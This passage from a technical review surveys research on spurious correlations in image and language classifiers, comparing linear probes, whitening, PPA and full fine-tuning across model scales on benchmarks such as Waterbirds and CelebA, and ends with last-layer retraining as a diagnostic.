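The head's training objective then decides how much weight the background gets. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why ordinary training tends to favor it. When a linear head can separate the training data, logistic regression with a very small penalty on the weights approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the smallest weight vector w that puts every training example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. Suppose we describe the features by uncorrelated directions, where direction k has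 variance λₖ, and let vₖ be the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The quantity that training minimizes is then

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ² / λₖ

The head can therefore rely on a high-variance direction with small weights. If the background direction has a standard deviation of 5 and the bird direction has one of 1, using the background adds 1/25 as much to the squared weight norm as using the bird to the same extent. The head must still correctly classify the few training pictures with misleading backgrounds, but it can do so with small weights on many irrelevant features. In simulations with 1,000 examples, Holstege and colleagues found that ordinary training failed on the worst group in this way once there were enough noise features to fit the exceptions.

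Their remedy is to whiten the features before fitting the head, which rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. Whitening needs no group labels, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the negation cue may not be a high-variance direction. The main experiments used encoders already fine-tuned on the task, so the gain may differ in size for an encoder that has only been pretrained.

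The weights of the trained head also show the tendency of ordinary training to pick up spurious correlations. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. They started each class's weight vector at the text embedding of the class name, then trained the head on Waterbirds. The "landbird" vector moved toward "forest", "bamboo" and "grass", and the "waterbird" vector moved toward "lake", "boat" and "pond".

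They then removed all minority-group images from the training data, so the shortcut held for every remaining image, and the probe's worst-group accuracy was 43.2%. Adding a penalty that kept both class vectors equally similar to each word naming a shortcut raised it to 57.9%. The same penalty with random unrelated words gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from naming the right shortcuts.

### Removing the background from the features

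In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to delete background information from the features of a frozen ResNet-50, a RegNetY and DINOv2 on Waterbirds.

Their first method deletes individual features. They outlined the bird in every training picture, estimated which pixels each feature responds to, and ranked the features by how much more they respond to the bird than to the background. Keeping only the top 100 of the ResNet-50's 2,048 features raised the probe's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. The RegNetY also improved, but DINOv2 did not, probably because each of its features mixes bird and background.

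The second method looks for better directions before deleting any. It uses background labels to train a linear autoencoder, a pair of linear maps that encode and reconstruct the features. The autoencoder splits each feature vector into a part that predicts the label, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder. With the ResNet-50, a probe on the label part alone reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after the researchers reduced that part to its 20 directions of highest variance.

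For comparison, a linear head trained on the original pretrained ResNet-50 features, using pictures in which the background did not predict the label, reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.9%. The features were therefore already good enough for that accuracy, and the ordinary probe fell more than 20 points short because of how it weighted them.

The same experiments support the variance explanation for features not fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Keeping only the 20 highest-variance directions of the original ResNet-50 features lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 51.3%. Darbinyan and colleagues note that such directions usually contain spurious features.

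Their baseline also differs by almost ten points from the 69.7% that Mehta and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pretraining. Darbinyan and colleagues used an exact solver without regularization, and they note that stochastic gradient descent can find quite different heads, some with higher worst-group accuracy, especially with early stopping. This gap between two ordinary probes on the same kind of encoder is larger than most of the effects of model size in the ImageNet rows above, so comparisons of encoders should use the same solver for every head.

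### Larger models without any training

CLIP and similar models can classify pictures without a trained head, which is called zero-shot classification. The model embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose phrase is closest to the picture in the embedding space. This method doesn't use the Waterbirds training set, so it cannot learn the shortcut from that set, and one might expect it to improve steadily with scale.

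Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that it does not. They tested CLIP models of three sizes with various pretraining datasets, and language models from 70 million to 12 billion weights. As models and pretraining data grew, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened. The models were much better at recognizing the spurious attribute:

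| Worst-group accuracy, zero-shot (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the label | 59.4 | 77.7 | 59.3 | 76.5 |
| Predicting the spurious attribute | 90.6 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 92.4 |

Unlike label prediction, attribute prediction improved with scale. Asking the model to ignore the attribute raised worst-group accuracy by two points on Waterbirds and nine on CelebA, but lowered it by six on CivilComments.

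Setlur and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of pretraining. Waterbirds mostly appear near water on the internet too, so the words "waterbird" and "water" are paired with nearly the same pictures, and training gives the two words nearly the same embedding. More data from the same source repeats the correlation. In their model, the zero-shot label classifier stays worse than chance on the worst group even with unlimited data.

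The features did improve with scale. When Setlur and colleagues trained linear heads with group labels on the same CLIP encoders, worst-group accuracy rose with scale on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, an ordinary probe on a large CLIP encoder reached 70.7%, while one trained with group labels reached 93.2%. The features supported more robust heads than either the class names or ordinary training produced.

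One remedy uses the models' skill at recognizing backgrounds. The user describes the spurious attribute in words, the model labels every training image for that attribute, and group DRO trains a head on the resulting groups. This reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, two points below the version with true group labels, but it requires knowing the spurious attribute in advance.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

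*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces PPA, a three-step method for training a better head on frozen CLIP features when the shortcut has not been identified.

**Project.** The first step builds a classifier that is bad on purpose, so that its mistakes reveal the minority groups. Let the rows of Z be the text embeddings of the class names. The matrix

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

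removes from a picture's features x everything that lies along those embeddings. A linear classifier trained on Πx has lost much of the information about the bird, so it depends more on the background. It tends to get waterbirds on land and landbirds on water wrong.

Each training picture gets a pseudo-group, defined by its label and whether the biased classifier got it right, so two classes give four pseudo-groups. A new linear head, trained on the full features, learns to predict the pseudo-group instead of the class. During training, the loss adds τ · ln β to each pseudo-group's score, where β is the pseudo-group's share of the data and τ is a constant near 1. With τ = 1, a pseudo-group with 1% of the data gets ln 0.01 = −4.6, and one with 70% gets −0.4, so the rare pseudo-group's score has to rise by about four points to make up the difference. This adjustment is removed at prediction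 time, so rare pseudo-groups no longer have their scores lowered relative to common ones.

The final step, aggregation, adds the weight vectors of the pseudo-groups that share a class. This produces an ordinary head with one weight vector per class, which takes no extra compute to run.

Zhu and colleagues present this head as the optimal one for the average error over groups, but the proof has a gap. The optimal rule adds up exp(h − ln β) over the groups of a class, where h is a group's score, while the method adds up h − ln β. The two sums can rank the classes differently. The case for PPA therefore rests on its results, which on Waterbirds are as follows:

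| CLIP encoder | Zero-shot WGA (%) | Ordinary probe (%) | PPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.2 | 7.9 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 33.6 | 62.9 | 83.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 83.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.0 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 26.5 | 65.9 | 87.2 |

The ordinary probe's 7.9% on the ResNet-50 looks like an outlier, since even a ResNet-18 with ImageNet pretraining reached 61.2% in tests by Mehta and colleagues. PPA adds 76 points on the ResNet-50, but between 18 and 27 points on the other four encoders.

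In the zero-shot column, accuracy falls from 47.0% to 26.5% as the transformers get larger or their patches finer, which fits the finding of Setlur and colleagues. However, zero-shot figures depend heavily on the wording of the phrases. For the same ViT-L/14, Păduraru and colleagues report 35.2% and Setlur and colleagues report 59.4%.

With the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, most of PPA's gain comes from the correction for group shares, which reaches 81.6% without the projection and 84.3% with it. The projection matters much more on CelebA, where it raises the result from 70.0% to 91.1%. Replacing the pseudo-groups with true group labels would add only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. Zhu and colleagues also applied PPA while training the whole ResNet-50, which gave 83.7% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, so keeping the encoder frozen made little difference.

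PPA lowers average accuracy, from 97.6% to 94.6% on Waterbirds with the ViT-L/14. It still uses group labels to choose the training epoch, and it needs a text encoder that has learned the classes. Zhu and colleagues mention X-rays as a case where CLIP may not have learned them.

The other benchmarks help separate the effect of a larger encoder from that of a better head. In MetaShift, the task is to classify images as cats or dogs, which appear mostly indoors and outdoors respectively. BAR has six actions, each associated with a place, such as climbing with rock walls. Living-17 has 17 animal classes, and some of their subtypes are rare in the training data.

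| Benchmark | Ordinary probe, ResNet-50 → ViT-L/14 (%) | PPA, ResNet-50 → ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 11.9 → 28.3 | 91.1 → 90.4 |
| MetaShift | 75.4 → 84.6 | 90.8 → 94.8 |
| Living-17 | 53.3 → 84.0 | 65.0 → 85.0 |
| BAR | 54.9 → 89.0 | 76.8 → 91.5 |

On Living-17 and BAR, the larger encoder raises the ordinary probe's score by more than 30 points, and PPA then adds very little. On CelebA, the ordinary probe stays below 30% even with the larger encoder, while PPA scores over 90% with either encoder. A plausible explanation is that Living-17 and BAR are hard because the smaller encoder represents unusual examples poorly, while CelebA is hard because ordinary training misuses features that are already good enough. Blond people are also the smaller class in CelebA, which an ordinary probe without class balancing handles badly.

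### Probes on recent encoders

Ordinary probes have not improved much with newer encoders of the same size. Researchers have tested the ViT-B/16 architecture on Waterbirds with at least six kinds of pretraining:

| Pretraining of the ViT-B/16 | Ordinary probe, WGA (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.3 | Mehta and colleagues |
| SWAG | 74.9 | Mehta and colleagues |
| SWAG, then ImageNet | 77.8 | Mehta and colleagues |
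| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 66.5 | Zhu and colleagues |
| CLIP, LAION data | 61.6 | Zaazou and Thomas |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 67.4 | Zaazou and Thomas |

The LAION encoder scores lower than the ImageNet encoder, even though LAION has about two billion captioned images and ImageNet has about 1.3 million pictures. The heads come from three papers with different training settings, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the table shows that the pattern seen with SWAG does not extend to every large dataset. The kind of supervision probably matters too, since captions often describe the surroundings along with the object.

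The newer features can support far better results. Zaazou and Thomas refitted the heads on group-balanced data and got worst-group accuracies of 91.3% with CLIP and 92.2% with SigLIP 2. They also trained ordinary probes on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples, and worst-group accuracy dropped to 24.5% and 21.9%, well below chance. Four CLIP encoders with different pretraining datasets scored between 19.6% and 22.3% in the same setting, so none of the four datasets made up for the missing examples.

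Zaazou and Thomas also retrained the encoders before probing them, so that a bird gets nearly the same features on any background. An ordinary probe then reached about 92% worst-group accuracy, even without minority examples. Larger encoders still did slightly better with the background largely removed from the features. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-H/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.0% with CLIP and from 92.4% to 95.6% with SigLIP 2. The retraining used bird photographs and backgrounds from the same two collections as Waterbirds, which probably inflates these figures. On natural photographs of birds, the gain over the original encoders was smaller, but still more than ten percentage points.

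The choice of encoder and task can affect worst-group accuracy as much as how the head is trained. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fitted ordinary heads on four frozen encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, and found worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% across Waterbirds and CelebA. Heads trained with group robustness methods averaged between 63% and 95%.

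In *DINOv3* (2025), a linear probe on a seven-billion-parameter model identified bird species with 92.4% accuracy on the photo collection that supplied the birds in Waterbirds. Knowing the species is enough to tell a waterbird from a landbird. But those photos show birds in their usual surroundings, where the background matches the species, so the result doesn't show how well the same probe would classify a waterbird in a forest.

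## Full fine-tuning as pretrained models grow

Research in 2020 found that larger neural networks could have lower worst-group accuracy than smaller ones, at least when training counted examples from small groups more heavily. A network with more weights than it needs can memorize its few minority examples and still rely on the spurious correlation for everything else. Full fine-tuning lets a large pretrained model do the same, since every weight can change and Waterbirds has only 240 minority pictures to memorize. If fine-tuning overwrites whatever a larger model gained from pretraining, the worst-group accuracy of fine-tuned models should stay flat or fall as the models grow.

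### Larger models without class balancing

Pham and colleagues tested this with ordinary ERM. They fine-tuned three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. They enlarged the models by adding layers in some series and widening layers in others. For ResNet and BERT, they also trained versions from random weights. They trained every model until it got all or nearly all training examples right, and averaged its error over the last ten epochs to reduce noise.

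They used CelebA for two tasks. One was the usual hair-color task. The other was to predict whether a person wears lipstick, with wearing earrings as the spurious attribute.

| Benchmark | Worst-group error as pretrained models grow | Worst-group error as models trained from scratch grow |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | falls | about the same |
| CelebA, both tasks | about the same | about the same |
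| MultiNLI | falls | about the same |

Without pretraining, increasing model size neither helped nor hurt performance on the worst group. Size helped only when the larger model was pretrained, so at least part of what it had learned in pretraining remained after 100 epochs of full fine-tuning on Waterbirds.

Pham and colleagues write that a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18.39% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than a pretrained ResNet-18. The size of the benefit is unclear because they do not specify whether they mean percentage points or a share of the smaller model's error. If the ResNet-18 had an error of 60%, for example, the ResNet-152 would have about 42% on the first reading and 49% on the second.

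Their models also did badly in absolute terms. They list a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, about 20 points below the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues, but don't name the model. Pham and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for all the models in a series, so some of the trend could come from settings that suited the larger models better.

A smaller replication had similar results and raised the same concern about tuning. The research notes *the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022), which grew out of a course project at Mila, describe fine-tuning pretrained ResNets with 11 random seeds each. Larger models did slightly better on Waterbirds and no better on CelebA. The notes suggest that the hyperparameters may have been wrong for a dataset as large as CelebA.

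### Larger models with class balancing

Class imbalance may also explain the flat result on CelebA, where the non-blond class is almost six times as large as the blond class. LaBonte and colleagues therefore varied model size and class balancing together. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five sizes of BERT, from 3.4 million to about 100 million weights.

They also recorded which models interpolated the training data, that is, reached 100% training accuracy. The 2020 research gave a reason to expect problems beyond that point, because a model that has fitted every example, including the minority ones, has little left to learn from them.

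| Benchmark | Do the models interpolate? | Worst-group accuracy as models grow, with suitable balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | the larger ones do | rises, and keeps rising after interpolation |
| CelebA | the larger ones do, though not with every seed | rises, and keeps rising after interpolation |
| CivilComments | the larger ones do | falls slightly after interpolation |
| MultiNLI | none do | rises greatly |

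Worst-group accuracy improved by up to 12% for models that interpolated and up to 40% for those that did not. These figures are probably percentage points, since Zhang's thesis reports a gain of 11.9 points for ConvNeXt-V2 on Waterbirds.

Without class balancing, or with a balancing method that did not suit the dataset, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew. The worst declines were on CivilComments, where the wrong balancing method could make worst-group accuracy collapse in large models. Average accuracy rose with size whether or not the classes were balanced, so anyone tracking it alone would have judged the larger model better in every case.

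A third model family, the Swin Transformer, showed the same pattern at three sizes from 29 to 88 million weights, so the finding does not seem to depend on the details of ConvNeXt-V2.

LaBonte and colleagues could not explain why results on CivilComments declined after interpolation while those on the two image benchmarks kept improving. They point to a simple linear model from the 2020 research, in which the harm from larger model size depends on how clearly the features show the spurious attribute compared with the core one. If this model applies, Waterbirds and CelebA would have a more favorable ratio than CivilComments, but LaBonte and colleagues did not measure it.

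The 40% figure may overstate how much larger models reduce reliance on shortcuts, because part of the gain on MultiNLI likely comes from getting better at the task in general. The smallest BERT has 4.4 million weights and the largest 109 million, and a very small language model does badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with or without a negation word. *AGRO* (2022), which introduces a method for finding groups with many errors, supports this explanation. In its MultiNLI experiments, larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy, but the gap between the two did not change.

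A rise in worst-group accuracy with no change in the gap is still useful to someone who deploys the classifier, but it isn't evidence that the larger model relies less on negation words.

### Probing and fine-tuning the same ResNets

These curves each cover only one of the two methods, so they can't be used to compare how much full fine-tuning and linear probing benefit from size. LaBonte and colleagues also ran the closest direct test of how method and size interact. They trained either the last layer or the whole network of five pretrained ResNets, from ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights) to ResNet-152 (58.1 million), with and without class balancing.

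On Waterbirds, balancing made the trend with model size much more favorable for both methods. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy considerably but did not change the trend. Neither result suggests that larger models help under linear probing but not under full fine-tuning.

We can't tell from this test how large the interaction is, because LaBonte and colleagues published the results as curves without a table of values and used different optimizers to train the last layer and the whole network. On Waterbirds, they also trained the last layer for fewer epochs than the whole network.

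Head size also complicates the comparison, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 produce 512 features per image and the three larger networks produce 2,048. A probe on one of those three therefore gets more features as well as better ones.

An experiment by Pham and colleagues suggests that the number of features by itself affects worst-group error. They kept one pretrained ResNet-18 frozen and trained unregularized logistic regressions on a growing number of projections of its features. Worst-group error on Waterbirds fell until there were about 1,000 projections and then stayed near 50%. Some of a linear probe's gain between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 could therefore come from having more features, in which case the gain would overstate how much linear probing benefits from better pretraining.

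One can get a rough number for the interaction by combining two papers. In the probes by Mehta and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 61.2% with ResNet-18 to 67.1% with ResNet-152. That is a gain of 5.9 points, or 15% of the errors. The corresponding figure for full fine-tuning is the 18.39% from Pham and colleagues:

| ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 on Waterbirds | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
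|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 5.9 | 15% |
| Full fine-tuning, if 18.39% is a share of errors | about 11, if the ResNet-18's error was 60% | 18% |
| Full fine-tuning, if 18.39% means points | 18.4 | about 31%, if the ResNet-18's error was 60% |

On either reading, full fine-tuning gained at least as much from size as linear probing did. But the two papers tuned their models very differently, so the small difference between 15% and 18% is uninformative. The table is useful mainly as evidence against a large negative interaction between full fine-tuning and model size.

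The choice of method also had a bigger effect than the choice of ResNet, at least after careful tuning. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% by fine-tuning a ResNet-50, while Mehta and colleagues' best probe on a ResNet-50 reached 69.7%. Both teams used group labels to choose their settings. The 16-point difference is nearly three times the probe's gain from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152.

### When the pretraining data also grows

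The ResNets and ConvNeXts above were all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) compared models pretrained on ImageNet-1k with models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which they list as having 12.8 million images. They used ordinary ERM to fine-tune three sizes of vision transformer and three sizes of BiT, a family of ResNets.

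| Encoder | Pretraining | Weights (millions) | WGA on Waterbirds (%) | WGA on CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | ImageNet-21k | 5.6, 21.8, 86.1 | 71.7, 85.5, 89.3 | 84.6, 91.5, 94.0 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet-1k | 5.6, 21.8, 86.1 | 41.8, 46.7, 44.6 | 85.7, 87.1, 88.0 |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k | 23.5, 42.5, 211 | 75.1, 77.5, 80.5 | 87.7, 89.8, 89.8 |
| BiT | ImageNet-1k | 23.5, 42.5, 211 | 63.5, 64.9, 60.3 | 90.9, 90.2, 88.3 |

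On Waterbirds, going from the smallest to the largest vision transformer added 17.6 points with ImageNet-21k pretraining and 2.8 points with ImageNet-1k pretraining. The largest BiT did better than the smallest when pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but worse when pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Linear probes showed a similar pattern, with larger models helping little unless the pretraining data also grew.

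The CelebA column comes from an easier version of the benchmark, in which the label is gray hair instead of blond hair and about 80% of the gray-haired people are men, so these accuracies are not comparable with other CelebA results. The smallest transformer's score is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 88.6% instead of 84.6%.

If full fine-tuning simply overwrote what an encoder had learned, models with the same architecture should have ended up with similar scores whatever their pretraining. Instead, the two largest transformers, which have the same architecture, finished 44.7 points apart on Waterbirds. The comparison with linear probes on a transformer of the same size is also striking:

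| ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds | Smaller pretraining set | Larger pretraining set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing (Mehta and colleagues) | 65.3% with ImageNet-1k | 74.9% with SWAG |
| Full fine-tuning (Ghosal and colleagues) | 44.6% with ImageNet-1k | 89.3% with ImageNet-21k |

Full fine-tuning scores lower than the probe with the smaller pretraining set and higher with the larger one. On the pessimistic view, the reverse should happen, because full fine-tuning should do more damage to a better encoder. However, the larger pretraining set differs between the two rows, and poor tuning may partly explain the 44.6%. Ghosal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.03 for all their transformers. With class balancing and another optimizer, a ConvNeXt-V2 of about the same size, also pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, reached 81.1%. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't always score low after pretraining on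 a small dataset, and larger models can sometimes still do better with such pretraining.

The largest transformer also trained for longer than the two smaller ones, at 2,000 steps rather than 1,000, or about 213 epochs rather than 107 on Waterbirds. The extra training probably made little difference, because when Ghosal and colleagues tracked the middle-sized transformer during training, its average accuracy stopped improving after about 30 epochs and its accuracy on minority examples after about 50.

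To check whether the models used the background, Ghosal and colleagues pasted each bird onto a water background and a land background. They measured how often a model that had classified the bird correctly gave the same answer on both. The largest transformer did so for 93.9% of the pairs when pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 71.9% when pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The test used all 11,788 birds in the photo collection behind Waterbirds, including those in the training set, so both figures may be too high. The gap still suggests that the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k relied less on the background.

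Even a well-pretrained model needs counterexamples. When Ghosal and colleagues removed more and more of the 56 images of waterbirds on land from the training data, worst-group accuracy fell for both models they tested. With 90% of those images gone, a BiT pretrained on ImageNet-21k was close to guessing, while the middle-sized transformer declined less. Good pretraining seems to let a model learn more from each minority example, so the benefits of scale on Waterbirds may not carry over to a dataset that has no such examples.

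*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that models pretrained on the largest datasets, LAION-2B and OpenAI's collection for CLIP, were less robust after ordinary fine-tuning than models pretrained on smaller ones. How much robustness the models lost depended on the fine-tuning settings, but among ViT-B/16 models, those pretrained on these two datasets remained the least robust.

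One explanation is that the models with the most pretraining data lose more robustness because they start out with more. According to the paper, this explanation is incomplete, because some models pretrained on ImageNet-21k started out about as robust and lost much less. The paper proposes pretraining dataset size as the cause. The kind of supervision could also matter, since the LAION and OpenAI models learned from captions and the ImageNet models from category labels.

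This is the clearest result in favor of the pessimistic view. But like the losses Kumar and colleagues measured, it concerns robustness to changes in the data in general, not worst-group accuracy.

### How strong the core features must be

A simplified model may explain why size helps in some experiments and not in others. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyzes a linear classifier that sees one core feature and one or more shortcuts, each of which is right with some fixed probability. Given the label, the features are independent of each other. With unlimited training data, logistic regression gives each feature an influence equal to its log-odds:

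influence = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is how often the feature points to the right label. The influences add up. On a picture where the core feature is right and every shortcut is wrong, the classifier is correct only if the core feature's influence is greater than the sum of the shortcuts' influences.

In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird's class in about 95% of images, or 19 for every one where it doesn't. To classify a waterbird on land correctly, the classifier needs evidence from shape and plumage that is stronger than 19 to 1. Class imbalance raises this threshold. Alavi shows that examples of the smaller class lose further influence equal to the logarithm of the class ratio, and that ratio is 3.31 in Waterbirds. Adding logarithms means multiplying odds, so the evidence from shape and plumage has to exceed 19 × 3.31, or about 63 to 1.

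| Training data | Odds the core feature must beat | How often it must be right |
|---|---|---|
| One 95% shortcut, balanced classes | 19 to 1 | more than 95% |
| One 95% shortcut, class ratio of 3.31 to 1 | 63 to 1 | more than 98.4% |
| Two 95% shortcuts, balanced classes | 361 to 1 | more than 99.7% |

Suppose a small encoder recognizes the bird 90% of the time and a larger one 97%. In this model, the larger encoder corrects the worst group's errors if the classes are balanced and makes no difference if they are not. LaBonte and colleagues similarly found that size helped most with suitable balancing. The model could also explain the flat ImageNet-1k rows, if none of those transformers recognized birds well enough to outweigh the background.

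The calculation leaves out much of what happens in fine-tuning, including changes to the features. A network that interpolates a small training set also behaves differently from a logistic regression with unlimited data. The bird is clearer in some real pictures than in others, so worst-group accuracy should rise gradually rather than jump at a threshold.

Alavi also fine-tuned six pretrained encoders, from ResNet-18 to CLIP's ViT-L/14, on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose from 54.7% to 85.4% across the six, but none stopped using the shortcuts altogether. Architecture, size, pretraining data and optimizer all varied together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that a large encoder can keep a considerable advantage when all its weights are trained. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues got 65.9% with an ordinary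 linear probe on a CLIP ViT-L/14, using the usual version of Waterbirds.

### Language models with billions of weights

The image models and BERTs discussed so far have at most a few hundred million weights. There is less evidence on larger language models. In the best-known comparison, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, two sizes of Llama 2 and one Llama 3 model on text with artificial shortcuts. They fully fine-tuned only BERT and adapted the Llama models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision.

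One of their shortcuts was the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews. They inserted it into every five-star review, 75% of four-star reviews, 50% of three-star reviews, 25% of two-star reviews and no one-star reviews. Subtler shortcuts included whether a text was formal or casual, and whether it imitated Shakespeare or Hemingway. They then tested each model on data with the same pattern and on data with the pattern reversed. The table gives the drop between the two in macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that counts every class equally.

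| Dataset and shortcut | BERT, 110M | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 31 | 4 | 56 | 10 |
| Yelp, author's style | 33 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Emotions, mention of a city or a country | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Emotions, author's style | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| Beer reviews, matching opinion of the aroma | 21 | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| Average of all twelve tests | 33 | 11 | 16 | 15 |

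The Llama models relied on the shortcuts much less than BERT did. They are 60 to 120 times larger, but they also had far more pretraining data and were adapted with a different method, so the table doesn't show whether size caused the difference.

The two Llama 2 models make a better comparison, and the larger one did no better. Its average is worse mainly because of a 56-point drop on "honestly", which was not statistically significant and probably reflects large differences between runs. Without that test, the average drop is 12 points for the 7B model and 13 for the 13B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may also be better at picking up subtle shortcuts, which would fit Llama 3's larger drops on some of the style and aroma tests.

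Weakening the shortcut with a modest number of counterexamples removed most of the drop in a fully fine-tuned model of ordinary size. When Zhou and colleagues inserted "honestly" into 80% of the five-star reviews instead of all of them, and reduced the other percentages to match, BERT's drop on Yelp shrank from 31 points to 8.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger models. It found that during post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant, models pick up accidental patterns in the examples. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the sum and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Something in the phrasing probably resembled training examples in which the assistant corrects a mistake.

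Murray and colleagues tested whether size helps by comparing the 8, 70 and 405 billion-weight versions of Tülu 3, an assistant whose training data is public. All three were fine-tuned on the same data, and all three learned the spurious correlations. The smallest model showed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. These tests measured how often a pattern triggers the wrong behavior, so the results are not directly comparable with worst-group accuracy on a benchmark.

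*Belief-Sim* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with training only the head, on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that predict how different groups of people respond to misinformation. It measures the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when a shortcut in the text is removed or altered. On one test set, Qwen's flip rate was 11% after full fine-tuning and zero after head-only training. Other flip rates were small for both methods, though more often above zero after full fine-tuning. This fits the worry that training more weights makes a model more sensitive to shortcuts. But the comparison does not vary size within a model family, so it does not show whether the difference between the methods would grow or shrink with a larger model.

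## How to tell whether fine-tuning damaged the features or only the classifier

A fine-tuned model can have low worst-group accuracy for two reasons. The encoder may no longer produce features that distinguish a waterbird from a landbird, or it may still produce them while the classifier puts too much weight on the background. The wrong predictions look the same in both cases, so low worst-group accuracy alone does not support the claim that full fine-tuning distorts the encoder's good features. The cause also determines the remedy, because a damaged encoder needs new training, while a bad classifier can be replaced in minutes.

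### Last-layer retraining as a test

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method that separates the two causes. They call it deep feature reweighting, and it is a form of last-layer retraining:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the biased training data as usual, and measure its worst-group accuracy.
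2. Freeze the encoder and discard the head. Run held-out examples with known groups through the encoder and store their features.
3. Keep the same number of examples from every group, so that the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the stored features. This is the new head.
5. Measure worst-group accuracy on the test set again and compare.

The encoder is the same in steps 1 and 5, so any improvement must come from the head. To find out what fine-tuning did to the encoder, one also has to run steps 2 to 5 on the pretrained encoder as it was before fine-tuning. Let W be the worst-group accuracy of the fine-tuned model with its own head, R₁ its accuracy with a retrained head, and R₀ the accuracy of the original pretrained encoder with a retrained head. Then

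loss due to the head = R₁ − W

change in the features = R₁ − R₀

If the second difference is negative, fine-tuning has damaged the features, at least as far as a linear head can use them.

Kirichenko and colleagues published all three numbers for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The fully fine-tuned network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, and retraining its head raised this to 92.9%. The same encoder without any fine-tuning on Waterbirds reached 88.7%. Fine-tuning therefore improved the features slightly, by 92.9 − 88.7 = 4.2 points, but produced a poor head that lowered accuracy by 92.9 − 74.9 = 18.0 points and accounted for 72% of the errors in the worst group.

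The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 pictures each, so a balanced set for fitting the new head has only 532, far fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. Kirichenko and colleagues rescaled each feature to unit variance and used an L1 penalty, which sets the weights of many features to exactly zero. They also fitted ten heads on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. This 5.2-point difference is larger than the 4.2-point change attributed to the features, so comparing R₁ with R₀ is only meaningful if both heads are fitted the same way.

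### Results on the four benchmarks

Retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | WGA, original head (%) | WGA, retrained head (%) | Average accuracy, original → retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments, 16 groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

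These results are close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set and uses them to train every weight. The largest difference is on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 77.7%.

A model that scores very poorly before its head is retrained can still have good features. With a stronger weight decay, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 24.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, but retraining the head raised this to 88.0%.

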